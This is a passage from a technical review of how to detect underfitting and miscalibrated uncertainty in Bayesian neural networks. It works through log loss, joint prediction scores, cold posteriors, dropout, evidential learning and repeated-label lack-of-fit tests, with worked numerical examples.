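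The preprint by Miani and colleagues reports a calibration error of 0.732 for the point estimate on Fashion-MNIST. This error can be at most 0.165 on the usual scale, so the reported value can't be on that scale. The values for the other methods and the other small benchmarks are also too large, so we should not use them to rank the methods.

The limits cast doubt on the claim that the loss-projected posterior improves calibration. On handwritten digits, the calibration error is at most 0.042 for the point estimate and at least 0.136 for the loss-projected posterior, so calibration got worse. On Fashion-MNIST the two ranges overlap, so the averages alone don't show which is better calibrated.

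The ImageNet values given earlier fall within the limits, but both methods were about ten points underconfident, so the lower calibration error did not come from correcting the overall underconfidence.

### Two different faults with the same log loss

Log loss is sensitive to confidence on every input, but it combines the quality of the average prediction with the quality of the spread. For a Gaussian prediction with variance $v$, the expected log loss is

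$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi v) + \frac{\sigma^2 + b^2}{2v},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the true noise variance and $b$ is the error in the predicted mean. With a noise variance of 1, the best possible value is 1.42. A model with the correct mean but a variance of 4 scores 1.74. So does a model whose mean is off by 0.94 and whose variance, 1.89, correctly allows for that error. The first model may have a posterior that is too wide or a noise setting that is too high. The second has missed structure in the data and needs a better fit.

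In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) tested whether such scores identify accurate approximations of the posterior. They compared eight approximate inference methods, plus dropout and ensembles, with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they treated as the true posterior. The networks were small enough for these runs to be a credible reference, with 50 hidden units for regression and two layers of ten units for classification. Every method used the same prior over weights and the correct noise level, so differences in the results should come from the inference.

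In the first of their two regression tasks, the prior allowed more variation than the data contained, while in the second it suited the data. Both tasks had a region with few or no training points. The table shows five of the methods. The error is the root-mean-square error of the average prediction, and the width is the average width of the 95 per cent interval over the test inputs.

| Method | Task 1 error | Task 1 width | Task 1 log loss | Task 2 width | Task 2 log loss |
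|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (reference) | 0.18 | 3.09 | 0.42 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 0.12 | 2.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 106.78 |
| Ensemble | 0.14 | 2.12 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 6.65 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.26 | 3.24 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 41.12 |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.22 | 3.71 | 0.53 | 2.62 | 1.27 |

Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximation, had the best log loss on the first task and the worst on the second. On the first task, noise alone would give an interval 1.96 wide, so its width of 2.01 left almost no room for model uncertainty, even where the network had no data. It scored well because its curve happened to be correct in that region. The reference was appropriately uncertain given its prior and received a worse score for it. Coverage didn't reveal the problem either, because every method's intervals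 contained all the test targets.

The size of this advantage is somewhat artificial. The errors in the first task are much smaller than the noise, whose standard deviation was 0.5, so the test targets must have been free of noise. Noise-free targets favour narrow predictions more than real observations would.

Log loss can obscure a difference in fit. On the first task, the error of mean-field inference's average prediction was almost 50% higher than the reference's, but its log loss was only 0.03 higher.

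The scores were more informative on the second task, where the reference and its stochastic-gradient version scored far better than the other methods. Even there, the stochastic-gradient version had a slightly better log loss than the reference, a difference within the variation between runs, although its intervals were 46 per cent wider. Its excess uncertainty did not worsen its log loss because the reference's own 95 per cent intervals were too narrow, containing only 86 per cent of the targets.

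The classification tasks followed a similar pattern. When the prior was too loose for the data, all methods had perfect accuracy, and several had a better log loss than the reference. When the prior suited the data, accuracy ranged only from 81 to 86 per cent, and the most accurate method had the worst log loss, 2.36 compared with 0.34 for the reference.

Yao and colleagues conclude that these scores do not separate the effects of a bad model from those of bad inference. Their results support this but are only indirect evidence about underfitting, because most of the poor approximations they found were too narrow. Log loss was a reasonable guide only when the prior suited the data, and nobody knows whether it does on a real dataset.

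### How tuning the prior can hide the fault

Researchers often try several prior precisions and report scores for the one that does best on validation data. For a Laplace approximation, a higher precision narrows the Gaussian and moves the averaged predictions back toward the point estimate. Choosing the precision with the best validation log loss can therefore hide a badly shaped posterior by shrinking it almost to a point. In the earlier model with 1,000 weights, raising the precision enough to correct the diagonal posterior at the training input also removed nearly all its uncertainty about the unfamiliar input. A table of accuracy and log loss would show the correction but not the lost uncertainty.

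The precision that a search selects also depends on which score it optimises. A search that maximises AUROC can select a posterior that badly damages the predictions, because AUROC doesn't penalise wide posteriors. Miani and colleagues tuned the Laplace baselines over six precisions from 0.1 to 100 but don't say which score they used. They calculated the precision of their own posteriors from a formula.

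After tuning, diagonal Laplace had a log loss of 0.922 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.325 for the point estimate. A narrow enough Gaussian would have come close to 0.325, so the tuning search either stopped too early or optimised something other than log loss. Diagonal Laplace can therefore underfit even after tuning, but a different search might have hidden this.

Underfitting can reappear when no validation data is used. Variational inference can learn the prior's settings by optimising the same objective that it uses to fit the posterior. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2026) reports that this can lead to severe underfitting because the objective favours posteriors that match the prior. Earlier work avoided the problem with a grid search that took more than 88 hours.

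Their solution gives the likelihood more weight and leaves the prior's weight unchanged. On image and text classifiers, it matched the accuracy of the grid search in under three hours. But giving the likelihood more weight is a form of cooling, which can compensate for either a bad approximation or too much assumed label noise, so we can't tell from the restored accuracy which of the two had lowered it.

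### Scoring several predictions together

All the scores so far treat each input separately. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what this leaves out with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. Both coins have a 50 per cent chance of heads on a single flip, but the chance of two heads in two flips is 25 per cent for the fair coin and 50 per cent for the other. The fair coin has only noise, while the other has only model uncertainty, which one flip would remove.

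To score joint predictions, one takes $\tau$ inputs at a time and computes

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta_m)\right),$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ are the sampled weight settings. Each setting predicts all $\tau$ labels before the averaging takes place, so the score depends on whether the samples disagree in a consistent way. With $\tau = 1$, this is the ordinary log loss.

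*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why the difference matters. A service recommends two films to a customer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. In one pair, each film suits a different type perfectly and the other type not at all, so each has a 50 per cent chance of success. In a second pair, each film has a 62 per cent chance. The second pair looks better when the films are judged separately, but it leaves about a 13 per cent chance that the customer likes neither. The first pair almost guarantees that the customer likes one of them.

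They also prove a general guarantee. Let $d$ be the divergence between a model's joint predictions and those of exact Bayesian inference. If the reward for a decision lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on those $\tau$ labels, then acting on the model's predictions loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. A divergence of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1. At a divergence of 0.5 or above, the limit is at least 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

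Osband and colleagues tested several methods on thousands of inputs from randomly generated two-class problems. A random network with two layers of 50 units set the true class probabilities, and the training sets had between 1 and 1,000 examples. The last two columns give the average excess log loss over a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Excess loss, one input | Excess loss, ten inputs |
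|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost the same on single inputs and differ clearly only when the score covers ten inputs together. On that joint score, sampling does much better than the single network, although its calibration error is slightly worse. Adding a random function to each member of an ensemble, which keeps the members different where data are scarce, also helps considerably. Osband and colleagues tuned every method on a combination of the single-input and joint losses, so tuning only for single predictions does not explain the poor joint scores of the ordinary ensemble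 and mean-field inference.

The joint score also predicted how well the methods made decisions. In a second experiment, each method repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions by drawing one network from its posterior and taking the action this network rated highest. Over 50,000 steps, methods with a lower joint loss gave up less reward, while the loss on single inputs was not significantly related to the reward given up. Sampling took too much computation to include in this experiment.

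These tests favour accurate Bayesian inference because the data come from the kind of random network that the methods assume. They resemble those of Yao and colleagues' tasks where the prior suited the data. A poor joint score on a real dataset could again come from the prior, the noise assumption or the approximation.

A good joint score does not guarantee a good fit either. For example, a point estimate might give a probability of 95 per cent to each label in a set of ten reliably labelled training pictures. Half the weight settings in the posterior might give every label 50 per cent, and the other half might give every label 99.8 per cent.

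| | Point estimate | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each label | 95% | 75% |
| Log loss, one picture | 0.051 | 0.289 |
| Log loss, ten pictures together | 0.513 | 0.712 |

Averaging in the bad half of the weight settings makes the loss on one picture more than five times as high, but raises the joint loss on ten pictures by only about 39 per cent. The good settings predict all ten labels well, so the posterior gets a better joint score for containing them. The bad half adds at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the joint loss, however many pictures are scored. Joint scoring can therefore make this kind of underfitting look milder, but it does not do so when nearly every sample is bad, as with the wide Gaussians that ignore curvature.

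Joint scores scale to larger problems. *Epistemic Neural Networks (2021)* introduces the epinet, a small add-on that represents an existing network's model uncertainty. On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a standard classifier hardly changed its loss on single pictures but greatly improved its joint loss. The classifier with the epinet outperformed an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer weights than two of them. *Experts Don't Cheat (2024)* points out that this line of work uses joint prediction mainly to evaluate models and still trains them on one label at a time. The theory that justifies such training assumes that the data come from a distribution of a known form.

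Joint log loss has not become a common standard. *Epistemic Deep Learning (2025)* observes that the many kinds of uncertainty-aware models have no common evaluation setting. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions (2025)* instead proposes representing every method's prediction as a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions over the classes. For Bayesian networks, it uses the individual sampled predictions, because averaging them can dilute their uncertainty. In the earlier example of three draws that disagree about a coat, the set preserves the range from 0.40 to 0.95, which averaging reduces to 0.65. The range shows how much the samples disagree, but not whether the training data justify that disagreement.

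## Tests on training points, temperature and the amount of data

Sampled networks should make similar predictions at a training input with a reliable label, so the most direct test for underfitting measures how much their predictions differ there. Other tests change the temperature, the number of examples or the labels, and check how the predictions change.

### Spread at the training points

In regression with known noise, the test needs three measurements at each training input:

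1. the gap between the point estimate and the label
2. the gap between the average prediction and the point estimate
3. the variance of the predictions across sampled weights.

If the squared gap between the point estimate and the label is typically far larger than the noise variance, the model has underfitted. If the point estimate fits but the average prediction is several noise standard deviations away from it, the posterior underfits. Small gaps are weak evidence of underfitting, because with 30 posterior samples the average has a random error of about a fifth of the samples' standard deviation, and the estimated variance is typically off by about a quarter.

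*NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to derive a standard for judging a model's variance. If the labels have no noise, any function that does not match every label has zero likelihood, so the exact posterior has zero variance at the training points. This holds for any prior that allows some function to fit the data, however poor the prior is otherwise.

With a little noise, some variance is legitimate. For a Gaussian process with prior variance $k$ at an input and noise variance $\sigma^2$, one label reduces the variance there to

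$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{k+\sigma^2} < \sigma^2.$$

Further labels can only lower the posterior variance, so at a training point an exact Gaussian process's variance never exceeds the noise variance of that point's label. Heiss and colleagues expect the same of most reasonable priors, though it is not true of all of them. Suppose the true value is either −2 or 2, with equal prior probability, the noise variance is 1 and the label is 0. The exact posterior still gives each value a probability of 50 per cent, so its variance is 4.

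Apart from that exception, comparing the variance with both the true and the assumed noise variance can distinguish underfitting caused by the noise setting from underfitting caused by the approximation. In the earlier model with 1,000 weights, suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 but the model assumes 1. The exact posterior's variance of 0.999 lies between the two, which suggests that the noise setting is the cause. Diagonal Laplace's variance of 500 exceeds both, so the approximation must also contribute.

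### Dropout at the training points

Heiss and colleagues applied this standard to Monte Carlo dropout, which some researchers interpret as approximating a Bayesian posterior. At every training point in a one-dimensional regression example, the standard deviation of its predictions was more than 100 times that of the noise.

They argue that this can't be a correct posterior. A Gaussian posterior that wide assigns at least 32 per cent probability to the true function being more than 100 noise standard deviations from the label. If the model's assumptions hold, a correct posterior's probabilities match the actual frequencies on average, but Gaussian noise moves a label that far with probability below $10^{-2173}$.

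Heiss and colleagues consider three possible reasons: dropout approximates the posterior badly, its prior does not suit the data, or they kept witnessing almost impossible events. They dismiss the last and regard a Gaussian prior over weights as reasonable, which leaves the poor approximation as the remaining explanation. The factor of 100 is a poor guide to how wide the band would look on a plot, because the data had almost no noise to compare it with. The shape of the band is more informative. Across ten test functions with eight noiseless training points each, dropout consistently gave a band that did not narrow at the data. Multiplying the band by a constant can't correct this, because it would shrink the uncertainty everywhere.

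They also drew 200 functions from the Gaussian prior that dropout is supposed to assume, which rules out an unsuitable prior as the cause of dropout's poor results. On one-dimensional functions, dropout had an average log loss of −0.34, worse than both their own method (−1.65) and a band of constant width (−0.86). The constant band used the average prediction from their method, so part of dropout's deficit against the band may come from its average prediction rather than its spread.

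A related check measures how well each sampled network fits. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) compares the variance across all dropout samples with the variance across only those whose loss is close to the original network's. On a credit approval dataset, the full set included worse models and had a larger variance. However, the cutoff was the average increase in loss under dropout, so some samples were almost certain to exceed it. Exact posterior samples also have a higher training loss than the point estimate, so a moderate increase is not a fault in itself.

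### When the training-point test misleads

A method that reports no uncertainty anywhere passes the test. Passing is also weak evidence for a method designed to pass. Heiss and colleagues, for example, train a second output to be near zero at the training points and large elsewhere, so a low value at those points does not show that their method approximates a posterior well. The test is more informative when combined with the spread at inputs far from the data.

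A method can also fail a test on training points because it did not train on all of them. In one ensemble that Heiss and colleagues tested, 20 per cent of the data was held out to choose the members, and the uncertainty at one training point was large. When they continued training the members on all the data, the uncertainty there became small. The original uncertainty was appropriate because the members had not learned that point's label.

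Uncertainty at training points is harder to test when labels are noisy. Heiss and colleagues state their requirement only for negligible noise, because with large noise the model should remain uncertain at a training point unless many other training points are nearby. In classification, there is no noise variance to compare with. We can still compare the average's training log loss with the point estimate's, but this can't show whether the average's extra uncertainty is justified.

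The fault matters most when a method uses its uncertainty to choose the next experiment. In Bayesian optimisation, an algorithm looks for the highest value of an unknown function and often tries the input with the highest plausible value. If the uncertainty is the same everywhere, the algorithm may repeat the best input it has already tried and learn nothing. Yet in the experiments of Heiss and colleagues, dropout fell short of the maximum by an average of 7.0 per cent on ten-dimensional problems, against 8.4 per cent for their own method, though it did worse than their method in five and twenty dimensions. Their search procedure widened the uncertainty whenever a method proposed an input close to an old one, which partly compensated for dropout's fault.

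### What cooling reveals

The temperature test compares the log loss on test data of predictions averaged over posterior samples, drawn at $T = 1$ and at slightly lower temperatures. It does not require a known noise level. If cooling lowers the loss, the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits. *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a particular definition of underfitting. The paper is also a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*.

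They cool only the likelihood. With $\lambda = 1/T$, the posterior is

$$p_\lambda(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D\mid\theta)^\lambda\,p(\theta).$$

Two losses matter. The test loss scores the averaged prediction on new data, while the training loss scores each sampled network separately and then averages the scores:

$$B(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_\lambda}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\Big], \qquad G(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_\lambda}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{n}\log p(D\mid\theta)\Big].$$

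They say a cold posterior effect exists when the derivative of $B$ at $\lambda = 1$ is negative, so that $B$ falls as $\lambda$ rises from 1. A posterior underfits when another distribution over the weights has both a lower training loss and a lower test loss.

The proof needs only one more fact. Raising $\lambda$ slightly shifts probability toward weights that fit the training data better, so the training loss falls. The rate at which it falls depends on how much the fit varies between samples:

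$$\frac{dG}{d\lambda} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\sim p_\lambda}\big(\log p(D\mid\theta)\big) \le 0.$$

(The printed version omits the factor $1/n$, which doesn't affect the sign.) If a slightly colder posterior also lowers the test loss, it fits both the training and test data better, so the posterior at $T=1$ underfits.

The part of this argument about training loss holds for any posterior whose samples differ in how well they fit the training data. In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 constrained directions and 40,960 pictures, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the training loss by about 0.011 per picture, whether or not anything is wrong. A drop in training loss is therefore not evidence of a fault, and the result of the test depends only on the test loss.

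### Two details that affect the temperature test

The training loss in the theorem differs from the loss of the averaged prediction, which this report uses to define posterior underfitting. Cooling can lower one while raising the other. Suppose a model has only three possible weight settings, equally plausible before training, and that they give two training labels these probabilities:

| Weight setting | First label | Second label |
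|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Setting C has the highest likelihood, so cooling shifts the posterior toward it. As $T$ falls from 1 to near 0, the average loss of individual samples falls from 0.99 to 0.80 per label. But the loss of the averaged prediction rises from 0.75 to 0.80, because cooling reduces the weight of A and B, which compensate for each other's errors. Anyone running the test should therefore report both training losses.

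The effect of cooling also depends on whether one cools the prior along with the likelihood. Suppose one weight setting has a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior probability of 0.2, and a second has a likelihood of 0.3 and a prior probability of 0.8. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives 0.18 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Cooling both factors therefore concentrates the posterior on the second setting, which fits worse, while cooling only the likelihood favours the first. So the theorem's guarantee about the training loss does not hold when one cools the whole posterior, as the original experiments on cold posteriors did. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, cooling the whole posterior is equivalent to cooling the likelihood and narrowing the prior, and the narrower prior can pull the weights away from a good fit.

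### Why the temperature test does not identify the cause

The proof does not depend on why the fit is poor, so the theorem applies to each of the causes that Noci and colleagues isolated.

Zhang and colleagues also show that cooling amounts to changing the model's prior and likelihood together. In classification, one can see this by dividing each cooled probability by its total over the classes:

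$$p(y\mid x,\theta)^\lambda = \frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)^\lambda}{Z(x,\theta)} \times Z(x,\theta), \qquad Z(x,\theta)=\sum_{c} p(c\mid x,\theta)^\lambda.$$

The fraction is a valid likelihood. The remaining factor does not depend on the observed label, so it can be part of a prior that depends on the training inputs. With two classes and $\lambda = 2$, a network that is 95 per cent confident in the recorded label has a new likelihood of 0.997 and an extra prior factor of 0.905. For a network that gives each class 50 per cent, both are 0.5. Cooling therefore favours the confident network through both the prior and the likelihood, so we can't tell from a better test loss whether the prior or the likelihood needed correcting.

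The theorem also concerns exact posteriors. If a sampler works poorly at $T=1$ and better at a lower temperature, the test loss can fall even if the exact posterior's test loss would not. Cold posteriors are hard to sample, so sampling error can also hide a real improvement. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) proposes choosing the temperature by maximising a likelihood during the sampler's warm-up, which avoids sampling at many temperatures. Establishing a cold posterior effect still requires comparing the test loss at the chosen temperature with the test loss at $T=1$.

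A negative result is also hard to interpret. Cooling stopped helping when Aitchison added label errors to the data. On such data, averaging may still be less confident about the training labels than the point estimate is, but that lower confidence helps on new data.

### Whether uncertainty falls as data accumulate

Another test is to train the same method on increasingly large samples from one source and measure its model uncertainty on a fixed set of inputs. More data should reduce this uncertainty, so a constant or rising value suggests a fault.

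The rule holds only on average, even for exact inference. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this for an unknown success rate. If every rate is equally plausible at first and $t$ is the number of trials so far plus two, the next trial multiplies the variance by $t/(t+1)$ on average. But a surprising result can raise the variance. After eight successes in eight trials, it is 0.0082. A ninth success lowers it to 0.0069, while a failure raises it to 0.0124. The test should therefore average over many inputs and, if possible, over several training sets.

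In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) ran this test on six classifiers. They used two synthetic datasets, each with two features and two overlapping classes, and knew the true class probabilities at every point. They trained each classifier on between 250 and 10,000 examples from each dataset and measured the standard deviation of its estimated class probability.

Average uncertainty on the test set fell or stayed constant for an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of each class. It rose only for evidential deep learning, in which a single network predicts a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Grefsrud and colleagues call the evidential uncertainties hard to interpret and warn against generalising beyond their data. Earlier, in 2024, Fellaji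 and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles and dropout also failed, so the result depends on the task or the settings.

Counting a constant value as a pass is also generous. On inputs far from the training data, where uncertainty should be high, most of the neural networks reported almost none at any dataset size, so it could not fall any further.

### Why evidential uncertainty need not fall

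The loss used in evidential learning suggests an explanation. For two classes, the network predicts a mean probability $m$ and a total count $S$, which is meant to represent the amount of evidence. The variance of the class probability is then

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{S+1}.$$

In Bayesian inference with repeated observations of one input, each new label adds one to $S$, so the variance shrinks toward zero. In evidential learning, $S$ is simply another output of the network. For a label $y$ equal to 0 or 1, the standard loss is, up to a constant factor,

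$$(y-m)^2 + \frac{m(1-m)}{S+1} + \text{a penalty on misleading evidence}.$$

The middle term pushes $S$ up, and the penalty limits it. Training averages this loss over the examples, so once there are enough examples near an input, the best values of $m$ and $S$ depend on how often each label occurs there and on the strength of the penalty, but no longer on the number of examples. If half the labels belong to each class and the best $S$ is 10, the variance stays at about 0.023 no matter how much data we add. With 10,000 labels for that input, the Bayesian variance would be about 0.000025.

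This explains why the uncertainty need not fall, but not why it rose. It may have risen because a network trained on few examples fits them too closely and predicts too much evidence, while a larger sample reveals how much the classes overlap. Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment does not test this explanation.

### Dropout and the amount of data

Ian Osband made a similar complaint about dropout in 2016, arguing that its spread need not shrink as data accumulate. The model with 1,000 weights shows why. Suppose its prediction at the training input is 1, with each weight contributing 0.001. Dropout at a rate of 0.2 removes each contribution with a probability of 20 per cent and otherwise multiplies it by 1.25, which keeps the average at 1. The variance of the prediction is

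$$1000 \times 0.25 \times 0.001^2 = 0.00025.$$

This formula does not include the number of labels. The table compares dropout with three other methods as the number of observed labels for the same input increases. The true noise variance is 0.01.

| Labels | Exact posterior | Exact posterior, assumed noise variance 1 | Diagonal Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 0.00025 |
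| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00025 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

In the table, dropout's spread is 40 times too narrow with one label and 250 times too wide with 10,000. The test detects a spread that does not respond to data, but it can miss severe underfitting. Diagonal Laplace stays about 1,000 times too wide, and the model with the wrong noise setting about 100 times too wide, yet both pass because their variances fall at the right rate.

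Uncertainty that never shrinks is particularly harmful when a system must learn by acting, because the system may keep exploring options it already understands. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue more generally that many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to such problems.

One option is to learn the dropout rate instead of fixing it. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) reports that model uncertainty then falls as the training set grows. The learned rates were near 0.5 on the smallest dataset and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000 examples. In the linear example, lowering the rate by this much would reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.5 to 4, so a much larger reduction would also require changes in the weights. The result contradicts the claim that dropout uncertainty can never respond to data, but it doesn't show that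 the uncertainty falls to the right level.

### Cleaning labels or adding missing data

If bad labels or missing examples cause the doubt about a prediction, repairing the data should improve that prediction. Nodet and George (2026) tested this in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, using handwritten digits and images of clothes. They grouped the original ten categories into two broad classes, such as garments for the upper and lower body. Before training, they gave one original category random labels and removed another. In one run, all the trousers had random labels and there were no bags.

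They then computed two estimates of variance from the single trained network, using its linearised version. Let $a_i$ measure how strongly training example $i$ influences the prediction at a test input. The estimates are

$$V_{\text{same}} = \hat\sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2, \qquad V_{\text{local}} = \sum_i a_i^2\,\hat u_i^2.$$

$V_{\text{same}}$ assumes the same noise everywhere and estimates it by the average squared training error, $\hat\sigma^2$. $V_{\text{local}}$ uses $\hat u_i$, an estimate of the error the network would make on example $i$ if it had trained without that example. This helps when a network has memorised a bad label. The training error on that example might be only 0.01, but if the label almost completely determines the network's prediction there, the estimated error without the example could be close to 1.

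A test input near randomly labelled examples should have a high ratio of $V_{\text{local}}$ to $V_{\text{same}}$. Missing examples should raise both estimates. The ratio identified test pictures from the randomly labelled category almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 for clothes and 0.97 for digits. $V_{\text{same}}$ was slightly better than $V_{\text{local}}$ at identifying the missing category, but its AUROC was only 0.69 for clothes and 0.80 for digits.

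Nodet and George then corrected the labels or restored the missing category, continued training, and recorded which wrong predictions became right. The ratio predicted which test pictures would benefit from corrected labels, with an AUROC of 0.94 for clothes and 0.91 for digits. Of the two individual estimates, $V_{\text{local}}$ better predicted which pictures would benefit from added data, with an AUROC of 0.68 for clothes and 0.81 for digits. These are averages over five runs, and the results for adding clothes varied considerably between runs.

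A large $\hat u_i$ can come from a bad label or from structure that the network has failed to learn. The variance estimates alone don't distinguish these causes, but the repair can help. If the prediction doesn't improve after someone checks the nearby labels and corrects any mistakes, misfit becomes more likely. The test also needs a second copy of the network that continues training on the unrepaired data, because extra training alone may correct some predictions.

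The experiment is less informative about posterior underfitting because it counts corrections to a single network's predictions. Those predictions can already be right even when averaging over a bad posterior produces high uncertainty. A test for that case could measure the point estimate and the uncertainty before and after the repair. If the point estimate was right throughout and the uncertainty remained high near clean, plentiful examples, the posterior or its noise setting would be the more likely cause.

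Nodet and George knew which labels they had corrupted and kept the examples they had removed, but a real user would have to pay for new labels or data. They derived their estimates for regression with squared error and left a proper version for classification to future work.

### Which explanations each test can separate

| Test | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
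| Fit and spread at training points, with known noise | Model misfit, too much assumed noise and a bad approximation, in most regression problems | Deserved and undeserved doubt when the true noise is unknown |
| Cooling the likelihood | A posterior that would predict better if it fitted more closely from one that would not | A poor prior, too much assumed noise, augmentation and sampling errors |
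| Adding more data of the same kind | A spread that responds to data from one that does not | A correct posterior from one that is too wide by a constant factor |
| Cleaning labels or adding missing examples | Bad labels from gaps in the data | A badly shaped posterior from too much assumed noise |

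## Tests that use a second answer to the same input

When the label noise is unknown, high uncertainty at a training point could reflect either real ambiguity or a fault in the method. A second, independent answer to the same input provides a direct measure of the noise. If two annotators nearly always agree on the kind of picture a model is uncertain about, the pictures are clear and the uncertainty comes from the model. Statisticians have long used repeated measurements this way to check regression curves, and several recent papers extend the idea to classifiers and language models.

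### The lack-of-fit test

Suppose a scientist measures a quantity at $m$ different inputs, with $n_i$ repeats at input $x_i$ and $N$ measurements in total, and then fits a curve with $p$ parameters. Let $\bar y_i$ be the mean of the measurements at $x_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the height of the curve there. The lack-of-fit test uses the statistic

$$F = \frac{\sum_i n_i(\bar y_i-\hat y_i)^2/(m-p)}{\sum_i\sum_j (y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2/(N-m)}.$$

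The denominator measures how much repeated measurements scatter around their own mean. It estimates the noise variance even if the curve is wrong, because it does not depend on the curve. The numerator measures how far the means lie from the curve. If the curve has the right form, the numerator also estimates the noise variance, and $F$ is usually near 1. Structure in the data that the curve does not fit makes $F$ larger.

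In the example below, each experiment has two measurements at each of four inputs.

| Input | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 2.8, 3.2 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 2.8, 3.2 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 2 |

The best straight line is flat at a height of 2 in both experiments, and it misses every mean by 1. The numerator is $8/2 = 4$ both times. In the first experiment the denominator is $0.32/4 = 0.08$, so $F = 50$. If the true relationship were a straight line with Gaussian noise, a value at least this large would occur 0.15 per cent of the time. In the second experiment the denominator is $8/4 = 2$, so $F = 2$, and a value at least this large would occur 25 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the repeats and estimated the noise from the distances to the line would get a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the first experiment, whereas the repeats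 give 0.28.

This formula does not carry over directly to a neural network, which may have more weights than there are inputs and may pass through every training mean. But we can test a trained network on new inputs that each have two measurements, $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the network predicts $\mu$, the true mean is $g$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-\mu)(y_2-\mu)\big] = (g-\mu)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\big] = \sigma^2.$$

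The noise drops out of the first expression because the two errors are independent. When both expressions are averaged over many inputs, the first gives the squared error of the prediction and the second gives the label noise. With one measurement per input, we can estimate only their sum.

### Two coins with the same forecast

The same reasoning works for yes-or-no labels. As in the earlier coin example, one coin is known to be fair, but the other now lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, both equally likely. The forecast for a single toss of either coin is again 50 per cent heads. But two tosses of the fair coin agree with probability 0.5, while two tosses of the other coin agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

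| | Fair coin | Coin with an unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two tosses agree | 50% | 82% |
| Variance due to noise | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Variance due to not knowing the bias | 0 | 0.16 |

The last row follows from the chance of two heads. If $p$ is a coin's true probability of heads, two tosses both land heads with probability $p^2$, so

$$P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2 = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

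For the second coin this is $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$.

If a million coins of the second kind are each tossed once, about half land heads, just as with fair coins. Tossing more coins once each does not help tell the two kinds apart. Someone who could see that some coins were heavier on one side might learn to predict their bias, which would show that the earlier 50 per cent forecasts reflected ignorance. But failing to find such a clue would not show that the coins are fair. Each input to a classifier is like a coin. Similar inputs can stand in for a second toss, but only under an assumption about which inputs are similar.

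Pairs of labels can also expose a fault that the calibration error misses. The earlier model reported 80 per cent confidence on every input, but it was right on 95 per cent of clear inputs and 65 per cent of hard ones. Suppose these are the chances that any one annotator would give the predicted label. Two annotators would then both give it for 66.25 per cent of inputs, compared with 64 per cent if the chance were 80 per cent for every input. A second label also provides an observed disagreement rate to compare with the relabelling probability that Adlam and colleagues derive from a model.

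The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. For the coin above, a few dozen pairs are enough to distinguish 82 per cent agreement from 50. If the two possible biases were 0.55 and 0.45, the two flips in a pair would agree 50.5 per cent of the time, and the difference from 50 per cent would take about 40,000 pairs to reach two standard errors.

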